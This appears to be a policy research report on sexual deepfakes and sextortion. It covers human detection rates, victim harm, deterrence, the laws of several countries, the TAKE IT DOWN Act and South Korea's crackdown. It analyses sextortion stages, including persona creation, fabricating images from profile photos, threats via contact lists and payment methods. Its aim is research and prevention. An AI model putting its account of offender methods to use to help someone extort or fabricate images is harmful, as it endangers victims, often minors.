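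A joke among friends can work better when everyone knows the picture is fake. The Australian interviewee who printed fakes on T-shirts for stag parties needed the guests to recognise his friend, but he gained nothing if they thought the scene had happened. Many of the Grok requests were jokes of the same kind. They show that an openly fake picture can be enough, but not that a crude one can, because Grok's pictures were photorealistic.

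A fake can also humiliate someone without deceiving anyone, provided that people recognise the victim. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues showed 1,925 adults one nude picture each and told them it was AI-generated. They asked participants to imagine that someone had made it from a clothed photograph with an undressing app and then shared it. Participants rated the harm of sharing at 4.22 out of 5 for female victims and 4.07 for male ones. The pictures were only moderately convincing, with realism ratings between 3.0 and 3.7 out of 5 in an earlier test. The study included no genuine photographs or very crude fakes, so it can't show whether either would have changed the harm ratings.

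Kugler and Pace found that telling people a video was fake reduced the harm they saw in non-sexual deepfakes but not in sexual ones. Together, the two experiments suggest that "everyone knows it's fake" reassures bystanders much less than an offender might claim.

These are bystanders' judgements. In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, victims' distress often came from having to prove that the picture was fabricated, which is harder when the fake is more realistic. Creatives Unite's *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* argues that a victim may feel exposed even when she knows the picture is fake, much as people stay frightened after a horror film. A convincing fake may therefore do more harm than a poor one, even if the offender would have been content with the poor one.

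Knowing that a picture is fake doesn't stop people from blaming the victim either. Eaton and colleagues' participants rated victims' blame at about 2.4 out of 5 on average, although the victims in the scenario had only posted a clothed photograph. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ* reports, from 321 people's responses, that blame and expected harm can also depend on whether the fake uses someone's face or someone's body, although participants thought the cases equally criminal.

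### Whether viewers can tell

An offender who wants a woman's employer or family to believe she posed for a picture needs it to look real. Experiments differ on how often people mistake AI pictures for real ones.

*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the situation of a victim's friends because it tested faces that people already knew. ChatGPT made a new picture of each of 100 celebrities. Participants identified 32% of the fakes but also judged 30% of the genuine photographs to be fake, so they were guessing. Knowing a face well made them more willing to accept a genuine photograph and, if anything, slightly worse at spotting a fake. Another group, who saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real, identified 56% of the fakes. A friend who can compare a suspicious picture with trustworthy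 ones therefore has a modest advantage.

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports the opposite, with people right 85% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalysed those answers and found that people had correctly identified 80% of ChatGPT's portraits as fake. When Kramer and colleagues tested invented faces from ChatGPT, people identified only 20% as fake, even though both experiments took their genuine portraits from the same online collection. Kramer and colleagues had adjusted each fake's general look to match a particular photograph, which probably removed the most useful clue. ChatGPT's image software had also changed between the experiments.

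*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain what that clue was. Participants were better at detecting faces from GPT-5 than faces from a generator published in 2020, apparently because newer pictures often look too polished and idealised.

How well people spot fakes also depends on which pictures they are shown. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately selected difficult cases, and his participants barely beat chance. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study of 50,444 people who recognised 76% of a broader range of synthetic pictures and 74% of authentic ones. An offender can make several fakes and send the most convincing, so the results for difficult pictures may be closer to how well a victim's colleagues would do.

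Video has improved more clearly. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed student volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of fakes from generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, against 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections. They called only 24% of the genuine clips fake, less than half the rate for the new fakes, so the researchers' conclusion that people can no longer tell fake from real is too strong. That conclusion does fit one open model that animates a photograph, because the volunteers recognised 25.2% of its clips as fake, about the rate at which they called genuine clips fake.

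In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), clips from an earlier model by the same company, which also animated photographs, were the easiest to catch, at 79%. They showed film, historical and nature scenes instead of a person talking, so the difference between the two figures isn't an exact measure of progress.

Sound can help people spot a fake. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), which included face swaps, altered lip movements and synthetic voices, hearing participants were right 88% of the time, compared with 76% for deaf and hard-of-hearing participants. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) found that people recognised 72% of deepfake videos and were as confident about fakes as about real clips. Cloned voices on their own are harder to detect. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues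 played people cloned and real voices of strangers, and listeners did little better than chance at telling them apart.

In each test below, guessing would give 50%.

| Study | People | What they judged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | 115 | Pictures of celebrities | 52% |
| Kramer and colleagues, with labelled photographs alongside | 127 | The same pictures | 58% |
| Pavão | 165 | Selected difficult pictures | 54% |
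| Guo and colleagues, before any training | 524 | Faces, with fakes from one of five generators | 57% to 89%, depending on the generator |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | 1,664 | Portraits | 85% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | Faces and voices, in separate tasks | 65% for faces, 54% for voices |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Silent clips of varied scenes | 60% |
| Shykula and colleagues | About 118 | Silent clips of people speaking | 53% of recent fakes, 76% of real clips |
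| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | Deepfake and real videos | 76% |

These figures probably overstate how well people spot fakes in ordinary life. The researchers told participants that some items might be fake, whereas someone who receives a picture from an acquaintance gets no such warning. Ivory and colleagues found that people leaned towards answering "real" even with the warning. Kramer and colleagues also did not allow participants to use mobile phones, on which small pictures hide flaws.

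None of these experiments tested sexual images, and most of the stills showed entirely synthetic faces. An undressing app keeps the victim's real face and usually her real surroundings, and invents only the body. Errors can therefore show in fewer places, though a partner who knows her body might notice one that a stranger would miss.

### When the victim says it is fake

A victim can tell people that a picture is fabricated, but some will go on believing it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a fake video that implicated a woman in wrongdoing. Of the 56 viewers who got no warning, 87.5% thought her guilty. Of the 50 who were specifically told that the video was a deepfake, 56% still thought so. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which had over 1,200 participants, also found that warnings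 lowered judgements of guilt, but warned viewers still judged a man more harshly than people who had never seen the deepfake.

Both experiments concerned guilt, and people may reason differently about a nude picture because it doesn't give them an account of events to believe. Still, the experiments suggest a fake that looks convincing at first can damage someone's reputation even if it doesn't hold up to scrutiny.

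Blackmail depends on this fear, because the victim knows the picture is false and the offender has to persuade them that other people will believe it. In one of Le and Döring's threads, a man reported that scammers had taken his cousin's pictures from social media and made highly realistic sexual videos, and that the cousin had paid repeatedly. Some commenters doubted that AI was involved. If the account is accurate, the videos frightened the cousin because they looked real. An openly fake picture would probably have been less effective, though some blackmailers succeed with no image at all.

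### Pride and excuses

Realism may attract people even when the fake deceives nobody. Some of the Australian interviewees were proud of their fakes, and friends admired the results. The Reddit post by the man who had given up ordinary pornography drew many questions about which software he used, so a convincing fake can attract strangers' attention too. But this admiration may fade as people learn how little skill a fake takes.

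The opposite argument is that obvious fakes make offending easier because they give offenders an excuse. One offender in Flynn and colleagues' study thought the harm lay in malicious fakes that "seem like it's a real image". Another accepted that fakes could compromise other people but thought his own was funny. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of earlier research, reports that people hold platforms less responsible for non-sexual deepfakes when the content is comic. On this view, more realistic software would remove an excuse and might deter some people.

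But offenders have other excuses that don't depend on how realistic the fake is. When a woman wrote on Reddit that her boyfriend had made sexual fakes of her, a few commenters defended him because he had already been intimate with her, and others called it technical curiosity. Henry and colleagues found that people thought fakes made only for personal use were less unacceptable than fakes made to distribute, and an offender can say "I never shared it" even about a perfect fake. Offenders can also still say "it isn't real", since the maker always knows the image is fake.

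Some people may also need little excuse to make a sexual deepfake. PsyPost (2022) describes an experiment with 290 British adults in which those with more psychopathic traits saw less harm in a sexual deepfake and were more willing to make one. This correlation doesn't show that seeing less harm leads anyone to offend.

The two arguments are compatible, because a picture can look real even when everyone knows it is fake. Grok gave users images that were impressive but openly artificial, so they could tell anyone who objected that the images weren't real.

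### Where the threshold probably lies

For still pictures, the quality level that matters most for uptake is probably a recognisable likeness on a plausible body. That is enough for private use, jokes and most humiliation, which together cover the most common reasons offenders give. Skilled photo editors could reach this level before 2017. The crude pictures made by the 2019 undressing program may have fallen short of it, but by 2023 undressing apps let unskilled people reach it.

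A fake needs more realism to pass for genuine, and this matters mainly for deception and blackmail. Generators of invented faces came close to that level in 2020, when only specialists used them. Kramer and colleagues show that a popular chatbot had reached it for pictures of real people by 2025. It is uncertain whether undressing apps had reached it earlier, because none of these experiments used their output. Their pictures could probably already fool an unsuspecting person glancing at a phone. If so, later improvements in still pictures will have brought in few new offenders who make fakes for private use or as jokes, but may have made fakes more harmful and blackmail more effective.

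Video reached the higher level later, at least for beginners. Shykula and colleagues' older material included face swaps from a collection published in 2020, and viewers recognised only 40 of 84 as fake, so specialists could already make short silent clips that often passed as real. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, the students who tried to make a deepfake fooled none of the judges. Software that convincingly animates a single photograph seems to have arrived between mid-2025 and early 2026, too late for its effects to show up in most surveys of offenders.

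By 2025, cloned voices were probably realistic enough to convince listeners who don't know the speaker. Sarfraz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. A voice adds little to a still picture meant as a joke, but it could matter a lot to someone who wants to impersonate a former partner.

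## Anonymity, the risk of being caught and the effect of law

Anonymity affects what an offender stands to lose by making a fake, while ease, price, speed and realism affect how much time, effort and money he puts into it and what he gets from it. He can try to hide from the victim, the company whose service he uses, the police or his friends, and he may care a lot about hiding from one and hardly at all about hiding from another.

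### Whom offenders hide from

Most ordinary offenders don't hide from their friends, because their friends are often the audience, as in the Australian interviews. Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, also quotes Cho Seung-no, a cybercrime team leader with the police in Seoul, who thinks many young suspects treated the fakes as entertainment to share among friends. Many told the police that they had not realised it was a serious offence.

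Hiding from the victim matters more. A man who makes fakes of a colleague for himself or to amuse his friends has a lot to lose if she finds out. But an offender who wants revenge may want the victim to see the picture and even to guess who sent it.

Many offenders also let a company know who they are when they sign in with a Google account or pay X to use Grok.

Posts on 4chan are anonymous by default, so their anonymity doesn't show how much posters value it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) read a random sample of 1,000 posts that opened threads on the site's board for adult requests and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual fakes. Posters often described the women as their girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Strangers can't identify a man who posts a coworker's photograph there, but someone from his office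 might, so he is relying on nobody he knows reading the thread.

There is little sign that ordinary offenders take much care to hide from the police. *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026) describes a South Korean man who offered on social media to turn photographs of customers' acquaintances into sexual deepfakes. Police caught him and 112 buyers, all men, who had sent him the pictures. Although the buyers had hidden from the women in the photographs, they had left evidence with the seller.

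An offender who shares fakes on a foreign app because his friends use it is also harder to trace than he would be on a Korean one, even if he wasn't trying to avoid being caught. South Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 58% of them.

This evidence probably makes offenders look more careless than they are. People who agree to an interview are less worried about exposure than those who refuse, and the police mostly catch people who hid badly. None of the researchers asked offenders how likely they had thought they were to be identified.

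### Certainty and severity of punishment

According to deterrence theory, people refrain from crime partly because they fear punishment, and the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Cesare Beccaria made this argument in 1764, and the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded from modern research that most of the deterrent effect comes from the chance of being caught and that longer sentences add little.

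Suppose one country gives every deepfake maker a 1% chance of seven years in prison and another gives him a 10% chance of about eight months. The average punishment is about the same in both, a little over three weeks, but deterrence theory predicts that the second country will deter more people. Many will treat a 1% chance as no chance, and seven years in prison at some distant date matters little compared with an immediate laugh. Whatever the sentence, being caught can also mean losing a job or having one's family find out. These consequences should matter most to the basically law-abiding people whom Cornish and Clarke call mundane offenders.

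Most of the research behind this concerns theft, violence and drink-driving. A sexual deepfake differs from these offences because the victim often doesn't know that it has happened, so the police can only learn of it after several other things have gone wrong for the offender. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of victims find out and 30% of those go to the police. If the police then identify a suspect in 48% of cases, the offender's overall risk is

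0.20 × 0.30 × 0.48 ≈ 2.9%.

If the police improve to 80%, his risk rises only to 4.8%. Better detective work helps, but more cases drop out at the earlier steps. Someone who never shares his fakes may face almost no risk.

The threat of punishment also has no effect on someone who doesn't know that the act is a crime. Some of the young suspects in Seoul may have been making excuses when they said they didn't know, but a longer maximum sentence could not have deterred any who were telling the truth.

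### What different countries punish

Early laws on intimate images mostly punished people who shared them. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) finds that many jurisdictions now punish sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult, and that a smaller but growing number punish making one or asking for one.

| Place | Conduct | Maximum prison term |
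|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching | 3 years |
| England and Wales | Making, or asking someone else to make | Magistrates' courts only, which have limited sentencing powers |
| Netherlands | Making or possessing | 1 year (2 years for sharing) |
| Florida | Making, or asking someone else to make | 5 years |
| Texas | Making or sharing | 1 year |
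| Victoria, Australia | Making, sharing or threatening to share | 3 years |
| Australia, federal law | Sharing | 6 years (7 if the offender also made it) |
| United States, federal law | Publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years |
| Canada | Sharing and, in some circumstances, threatening to share | 10 years |
| Republic of Ireland | Sharing, or threatening to, with intent to harm or recklessness about harm | 7 years |

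Scotland has consulted on making it an offence to create or request sexual deepfakes, and Northern Ireland's justice minister plans to add similar offences to a bill. A European Union directive requires member countries to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes, or threatening to share them, by June 2027, but they can choose whether to go further.

Under the offence that Parliament created for England and Wales in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, prosecutors must show that the person intentionally made or requested an intimate image without the subject's consent and without reasonably believing that she consented. They don't have to prove a motive, so "it was only a joke" and "I never shared it" are not defences. By contrast, NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) reports that South Korea's earlier law covered only material made to be spread, so it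 did not apply to a man who kept his fakes to himself.

Laws against requesting a sexual deepfake should be easier to enforce than laws against making one, because a request leaves a record with another person. A man who uses an undressing app alone leaves evidence only on his phone and with a service that may be abroad, whereas a man who asks a seller or a forum has told at least one other person, as the case of the 112 South Korean buyers shows. A ban on making these images may still change behaviour by establishing that the act is wrong, even when the police almost never learn of it, but nobody has measured how much.

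Maximum sentences range from one year in Texas to ten in Canada. Comparing them doesn't show whether longer sentences deter people, because these places also differ in policing, reporting and the age of their laws. By 2023, 48 American states had some kind of law on intimate images, but 2.6% of American adults still admitted to a deepfake offence in the surveys.

### Three forums around the TAKE IT DOWN Act

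The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the American federal law in the table. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and people could expect it to become law because the president had said he would sign it. A week later MrDeepFakes, the best-known sexual deepfake site, closed after a company it depended on withdrew its service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other sites where people share or request such material: 4chan and two sites they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

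They used a method called a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the two events. It works in five steps:

1. Count the weekly posts in a section devoted to fakes, and in the same site's other pornographic sections, from November 2024 to September 2025.
2. Find the weighted mix of the other sections that best matches the fakes section before 28 April.
3. Follow the same mix after 28 April, and treat it as the number of posts to expect in the fakes section.
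4. Subtract the expected number from the actual one.
5. Repeat the exercise for each of the other sections, as if it were the one affected, to see how often a gap as striking appears by chance.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the fakes section gets 100 posts a week and two other sections get 160 and 60. A mix of 40% of the larger section's posts and 60% of the smaller one's also gives 100. If those two sections later rise to 180 and 70, the mix gives 114, which is the expected level for the fakes section. If the fakes section then has 150 posts, it is 36 above that level. In the real study, the mix had to match the fakes section over many weeks.

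| Section | Weekly posts against the expected level | Rank of the change among all sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294.2 more | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes | 737.1 more | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 102.7 more | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | 17.0 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | 64.8 fewer | 8th of 48 |

Weekly posts rose clearly above the expected level in three of the five sections, and the other two showed no change distinguishable from chance. The excess was about a third of the section's average weekly posts over the whole period on 4chan, about half on Website A and about a ninth on Website B. Website A also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity around without reducing it.

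The 4chan result is the weakest of the three. With only ten sections to compare, the affected one would rank first by chance one time in ten. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so the period just before the vote is a poor guide to normal activity. Users choose their own labels on Website B, so some of the rise there may come from users labelling as "AI-generated" what they would once have labelled "celebrities".

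The study can't separate the law's effect from that of MrDeepFakes' closure because the two came a week apart. If MrDeepFakes' users moved to other sites, posting there would have risen even if the law had deterred some people. But these users probably account for only part of the rise. Han and colleagues' count implies that MrDeepFakes averaged roughly 160 posts a week, although the rate may have been higher by 2025, while posting on Website A alone rose by more than 700 a week. Website A also began to pull ahead in mid-March, before either event, at about the time of a British deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content.

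Better technology is a more serious problem for the method. New image generators make fakes easier to produce but don't affect posting in a section of holiday photographs, so a mix of ordinary sections can't show how fast fakes would have grown without the law. If better tools had increased posting by a half, it could still have risen under a law that cut it by a tenth. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write in places that the Act caused an increase, which is too strong. Neither event produced a visible fall on these sites, but a small deterrent effect is still possible.

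The study also covers only about four months of the criminal ban and none of the period when platforms had to remove images. According to *Reminder*, from the adult industry's trade association, the Free Speech Coalition, the ban on publishing took effect as soon as the Act became law in May 2025. Platforms had another year to set up a removal process, and they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request only since 19 May 2026, according to the American consumer regulator, the FTC (2026). The federal ban also concerns publishing and threats to publish, so someone who only asked for a fake on 4chan may not have broken it.

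Deterrence theory would predict much the same result. The Act raised the maximum punishment, but anonymous posters had little reason to think they were more likely to be caught. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three sites were taking material down. Website A, which seems to ignore removal requests, grew proportionally much more than Website B, which generally complies with them. With only two sites, this may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with people preferring sites where the risk is low.

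### South Korea, 2024 to 2026

South Korea is a better test because it raised the chance of being caught as well as the penalties. In August 2024 the public learned of Telegram rooms whose members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. The police began a crackdown on 28 August. That autumn the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such images, and to make them even without intending to spread them.

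Before the crackdown, offenders faced a modest risk. NPR reports that the police made arrests in 48% of cases involving fake sexual material in 2023, and that about half of the people tried received suspended sentences. Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*, reports that during the crackdown the police pursued 1,462 of 1,827 deepfake cases, or 80%, and made 1,438 arrests. If the two figures measure the same thing, the share of known cases that the police solved rose from about half to four-fifths. Prison remained unlikely, since the police detained only 72 of those arrested.

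The police also began to find offenders without waiting for a victim to complain. 뉴스토마토's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026) reports that a change in the law in June 2025 let officers work undercover in cases with adult victims. In the year to October 2026 they ran 879 undercover operations against online sexual crime of all kinds, up about 243%, and arrested 877 people. According to *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026), one such operation led to a serving police officer in Seoul, who investigators allege made more than 400 sexual fakes of people he knew over more than two years. If so, he continued after the penalties rose, although he was better placed than most people to know about them.

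Recorded deepfake offences jumped and then fell. The 2024 figures come from The Phnom Penh Post's *South Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes*, and the later ones from The Korea Herald, Jung and 김.

| Period | Reported deepfake offences | Average per day | Teenagers among suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 August 2024 | 445 | 1.9 | 80% (for January to 14 October) |
| 28 August to 14 October 2024 | 476 | 9.9 | As above |
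| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | 4.3 | 62% |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | 1,168 | About 3.3 | 59% |

In August 2024, victims who had kept quiet, or who had only just checked whether they appeared in one of the rooms, went to the police at once, so the jump in reports can't mean that offending rose fivefold overnight. The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* covers the first four weeks, when reports ran at seven times their earlier rate. Reports may have fallen later partly because attention faded and the backlog of old cases ran out.

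김 also gives the comparison that the police prefer. There were 1,176 offences from January to October 2026, about 26% fewer than the 1,603 in the same months of 2025. These ten-month totals are slightly higher than the table's totals for the longer periods that contain them, so they must use a broader definition. Both comparisons show a fall of about a quarter, so the choice of definition is unlikely to have produced it. The police credit tougher penalties and the government's wider response. But the penalties, arrests, undercover work and publicity all came within about a year of one another, so their effects can't be separated.

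Even after the decline, police were recording offences at well over one and a half times the rate of early 2024. Part of the increase comes from the broader law, which made watching a fake an offence for the first time.

The number of images points the other way. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports how many sexual deepfake videos reached the country's online content regulator for review:

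| Year | Videos |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 |

The regulator's monthly average rose about 65%, from about 1,320 in 2025 to about 2,170 in 2026, while police cases fell. Both can be true because the regulator counts videos, and one man can make hundreds, or one video can appear on dozens of sites. Some of the videos may come from abroad, and victims' advocates and police may have become better at finding and reporting them. Fewer people may also be offending, with those who remain making more videos. But offenders may instead have moved to places where the police are less likely to find them, in which case police cases could have fallen without any fall in offending.

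In 2024 four-fifths of suspects were teenagers, and The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* counts 94 children under 14 among 573 suspects. South Korean law exempts these children from criminal liability, so longer prison sentences can't deter them. By 2026 the teenage share had fallen to 59%. It could have fallen without fewer teenagers offending, because the police had started to pursue buyers and viewers, who may be older. If the 62% for the second year applies to Moon's 1,438 arrests, the number of teenagers caught rose to about 890, from 463 in the first eleven months of 2024.

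Police figures also reflect who gets caught, which may differ from who offends. In the Spanish survey, people aged 20 to 24 were more than twice as likely as those aged 16 to 19 to admit making a fake of someone close to them. A schoolboy is easier to identify than a man of 24 who shares pictures with strangers, because the boy's victim and audience usually attend his school. The lack of anonymity among classmates may therefore explain part of teenagers' share of the police figures.

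Japan offers a rough comparison with South Korea. Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026) reports that Japanese police handled 123 cases of AI-made sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, up from 60 a year earlier. The same image tools were available in both countries, so the fall in South Korea is unlikely to come from a loss of interest in them, which makes some deterrent effect more plausible. However, the Japanese cases are few and involve only children, and their rise may partly reflect a surge in reporting like South Korea's in 2024.

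An annual survey that asked young South Koreans the same questions would be better evidence than any of these counts. If fewer people admitted making fakes and fewer said that someone had made a fake of them, the crackdown would be a likely cause. If the survey also asked how likely they thought the police were to catch someone who made a fake, researchers could check whether the people who saw the greatest risk were the ones who stopped.

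## Sextortion: where generative tools help and where they are not needed

Sextortion offenders range from abusive partners and schoolmates to criminals who blackmail strangers in other countries for a living. A generative tool can help some of them a great deal and others hardly at all, depending on which part of the crime they find difficult.

### Types of offender

O’Malley and Holt (2022), in *Cyber Sextortion*, read media reports and court documents about 152 offenders and sorted them into four types:

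- offenders who target minors;
- cybercriminals who steal sexual images by breaking into computers;
- abusive partners and former partners;
- criminals, often abroad, who lure strangers into a sexual encounter online and then demand money.

Edwards and Hollely (2023), in *Online sextortion*, add spammers, who send threats by bulk email and have no image at all.

Wang and Pei (2026), in *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data*, used statistics to group offenders. They screened 1,152 search results from the US Department of Justice and kept 111 federal cases in which someone had made an explicit online threat to distribute sexual images. Two people coded each case on 17 points, such as whether the offender used a fake identity or received any money. An algorithm then grouped similar cases, and four groups fitted best.

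| Group | Offenders | Average number of victims | Used hacking tools | Received money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial extortion, mostly of adults | 10 | 22.9 | 0 | 8 |
| Sexual exploitation, mostly of minors | 87 | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| Technically skilled extortion of minors | 4 | 62 | 3 | 3 |
| Hacking and extortion, mostly of adults | 10 | 84.7 | 8 | 5 |

The ten people in the financial group needed little skill. Eight invented an identity, none used hacking tools, and eight received money. Across all the groups, 21 offenders received money out of about 27 who demanded it, judging from Wang and Pei's figures. The true success rate must be much lower, because failed attempts seldom reach a prosecutor.

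The group of four is too small to count as a type. Wang and Pei compare its members to sadistic offenders, but all four demanded money and only one made a sexual demand. Although three of the cases involved a victim's death, the four look more like financial extortion of teenagers than sadistic abuse.

Partners and foreign networks do not form separate groups in Wang and Pei's study, probably because few such cases reach federal courts. Raffile, Goldenberg and colleagues (2024) knew of only three indictments from the recent wave of financial sextortion when they wrote *A Digital Pandemic*, a Network Contagion Research Institute report. None of Wang and Pei's 17 points concerns AI, so their study does not measure how often offenders fabricated images.

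### Contact and persona

Edwards and Hollely analysed 23,705 anonymous reports that people sent to Scam Survivors, an online support forum, between 2013 and mid-2023. Almost all the reports that stated a motive described a demand for money. The forum's rules probably discouraged children from reporting. Most of the reports date from before 2018, so they show what offenders could do without generative AI.

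The offenders' methods changed little in ten years. Typically, someone posing as a young woman approached a victim online, moved the conversation to a video-call service, recorded him in a sexual situation and demanded money.

The offender made the first contact in 81% of the cases where victims said who did. Contacting someone takes almost no effort, so he is limited by how many accounts he can keep open and how many conversations he can manage. Platforms close accounts in large numbers. *Cybercrime and You* (2018) cites a single month in which Facebook disabled more than 14,000 accounts linked to sextortion and similar abuse. A chatbot can't prevent these closures, but it could let one person hold more conversations at once, and in better English. This would mostly increase the number of attempts. Raffile and colleagues found generative AI in only "a fraction" of large operations at the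 start of 2024, though chatbots have improved a lot since then.

Offenders could also create false identities easily before generative AI. Edwards and Hollely found that the offender's assumed name was female in 88% of the reports where they could infer a gender from it. Most offenders appeared to be in their twenties. Victims were told to send money to male names (42%) more often than female names (38%), which suggests that many of these women were men. Offenders copied photographs and videos of real women from social media and pornography sites. Some used software that joined recorded clips so that a woman seemed to be responding to the victim live on camera.

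Generative tools can produce a face that appears nowhere else online, so a victim would not uncover the deception by searching for the picture's source. This helps offenders deceive cautious people, but offenders were already deceiving many others without it.

### Obtaining an image

An offender who targets a stranger has to trick the victim into sending an intimate image, and many people refuse. Raffile and colleagues cite a Snapchat figure that 31% of the teenagers these offenders approach share a compromising photo. The other 69% give the offender nothing to threaten them with, so a tool that makes an intimate image from a public photograph could matter more at this stage than at any other.

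Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Traces of Abuse*, argue that generative AI lets offenders threaten victims without deceiving them first. They base this on invented scenarios rather than case files, but the method is in use. In Axios' *AI's darkest turn*, Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of online child sexual exploitation, describes scammers sending children explicit images made from a profile picture. The children had never spoken to a scammer or sent a photo.

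Skipping the deception also makes the offender harder to trace. Wyss and colleagues point out that an offender may reveal something about himself in each conversation, and that each platform he uses may hold different registration details. About three-quarters of the reports that Edwards and Hollely analysed named a second platform to which the conversation moved. An offender who sends a threat and a fabricated image in his first message leaves much less evidence. The service that made the image may have kept his payment records and uploads, but the police usually need a suspect before they can look for them.

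The victim knows that a fabricated image is fake and may refuse the offender's demands. Some offenders therefore use a fake as a first step. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that they can use fabricated images to coerce victims into producing real ones. If the police later find only the real images, the case will appear not to have involved AI.

### The threat

The offender has to convince the victim that people he cares about will see the image, so the victim's contact list can be as useful to the offender as the image. Edwards and Hollely suggest that Facebook was long the most common meeting place partly because connecting there exposed the victim's friends and family. Raffile and colleagues make the same point about Instagram follower lists. A generative tool doesn't help an offender who can't see whom the victim knows, and a privacy setting that hides the list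 weakens the threat whether the image is real or fake.

Writing the threat takes little effort because offenders copy one another. Raffile and colleagues found that victims often received word-for-word identical messages. Strangers seldom carry out their threats. In Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), 285 people described sextortion they had experienced before they were 18. Of those who knew the offender only online, 8% were aware that he had carried out a threat, compared with 33% of those who knew him in person.

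Bulk extortion emails rely on fear alone. The sender claims to have compromising material, offers no evidence and asks for payment in cryptocurrency. According to *Cybercrime and You*, criminals made these messages more effective by including passwords stolen from the recipients. A real password makes it easier to believe, even without a picture, that the sender has had access to the recipient's computer. Edwards and Hollely class such spam as sextortion, although there is no sexual image behind the threat.

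Research on ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money, also suggests that more polished demands would add little. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) thought that a language model would barely raise the share of victims who pay, which they put at about 30%. They thought payment depended mainly on the victim's finances, backups, insurance advice and policies. The comparison with sextortion is loose, because a frightened teenager has no backups or insurer and is probably easier to persuade, but he already fears exposure before the offender writes anything.

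### Payment

The offender still has to collect the money, and this stage exposes him more than the others. In the reports to Scam Survivors, 74% of those who named a payment method had been told to use Western Union, which requires a recipient's name and location. Edwards and Hollely used these details to find that 48% of the identified destinations were in the Philippines. The named recipients might be intermediaries, but the police could still question them.

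Offenders have since used a wider range of payment methods. In reports from 2022 onwards, Western Union and PayPal each accounted for 26%, with gift cards and payment apps making up much of the rest. Among the young people in Thorn's survey who had faced demands for money, 79% paid through payment apps, 23% with gift cards and 20% in cryptocurrency. Generative AI doesn't by itself open accounts in other people's names, and Wyss and colleagues know of no effect it has had on the payment stage.

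The median demand in Edwards and Hollely's data was a modest $700. It rose from $500 in 2013 to $1,000 in 2020 before falling back. The reports don't show how many people paid, so the $41 million that offenders demanded in total is a poor guide to their income.

### What an attempt earns

The share of people who get through each stage multiplies with the next, so it is possible to work out what an average attempt earns. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an offender contacts 1,000 people, 10% reply, 25% of those send an image, 20% of those pay, and the average payment is $200. His income per attempt is

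0.10 × 0.25 × 0.20 × $200 = $1.00.

The table compares this with three other methods, again with invented numbers and the same average payment.

| Method | Attempts | Share who pay | Income per attempt | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine image obtained by deception | 1,000 | 0.5% | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| Fabricated image | 1,000 | 0.2% | $0.40 | $400 |
| More convincing fabricated image | 1,000 | 0.3% | $0.60 | $600 |
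| Bulk email with no image | 100,000 | 0.01% | $0.02 | $2,000 |

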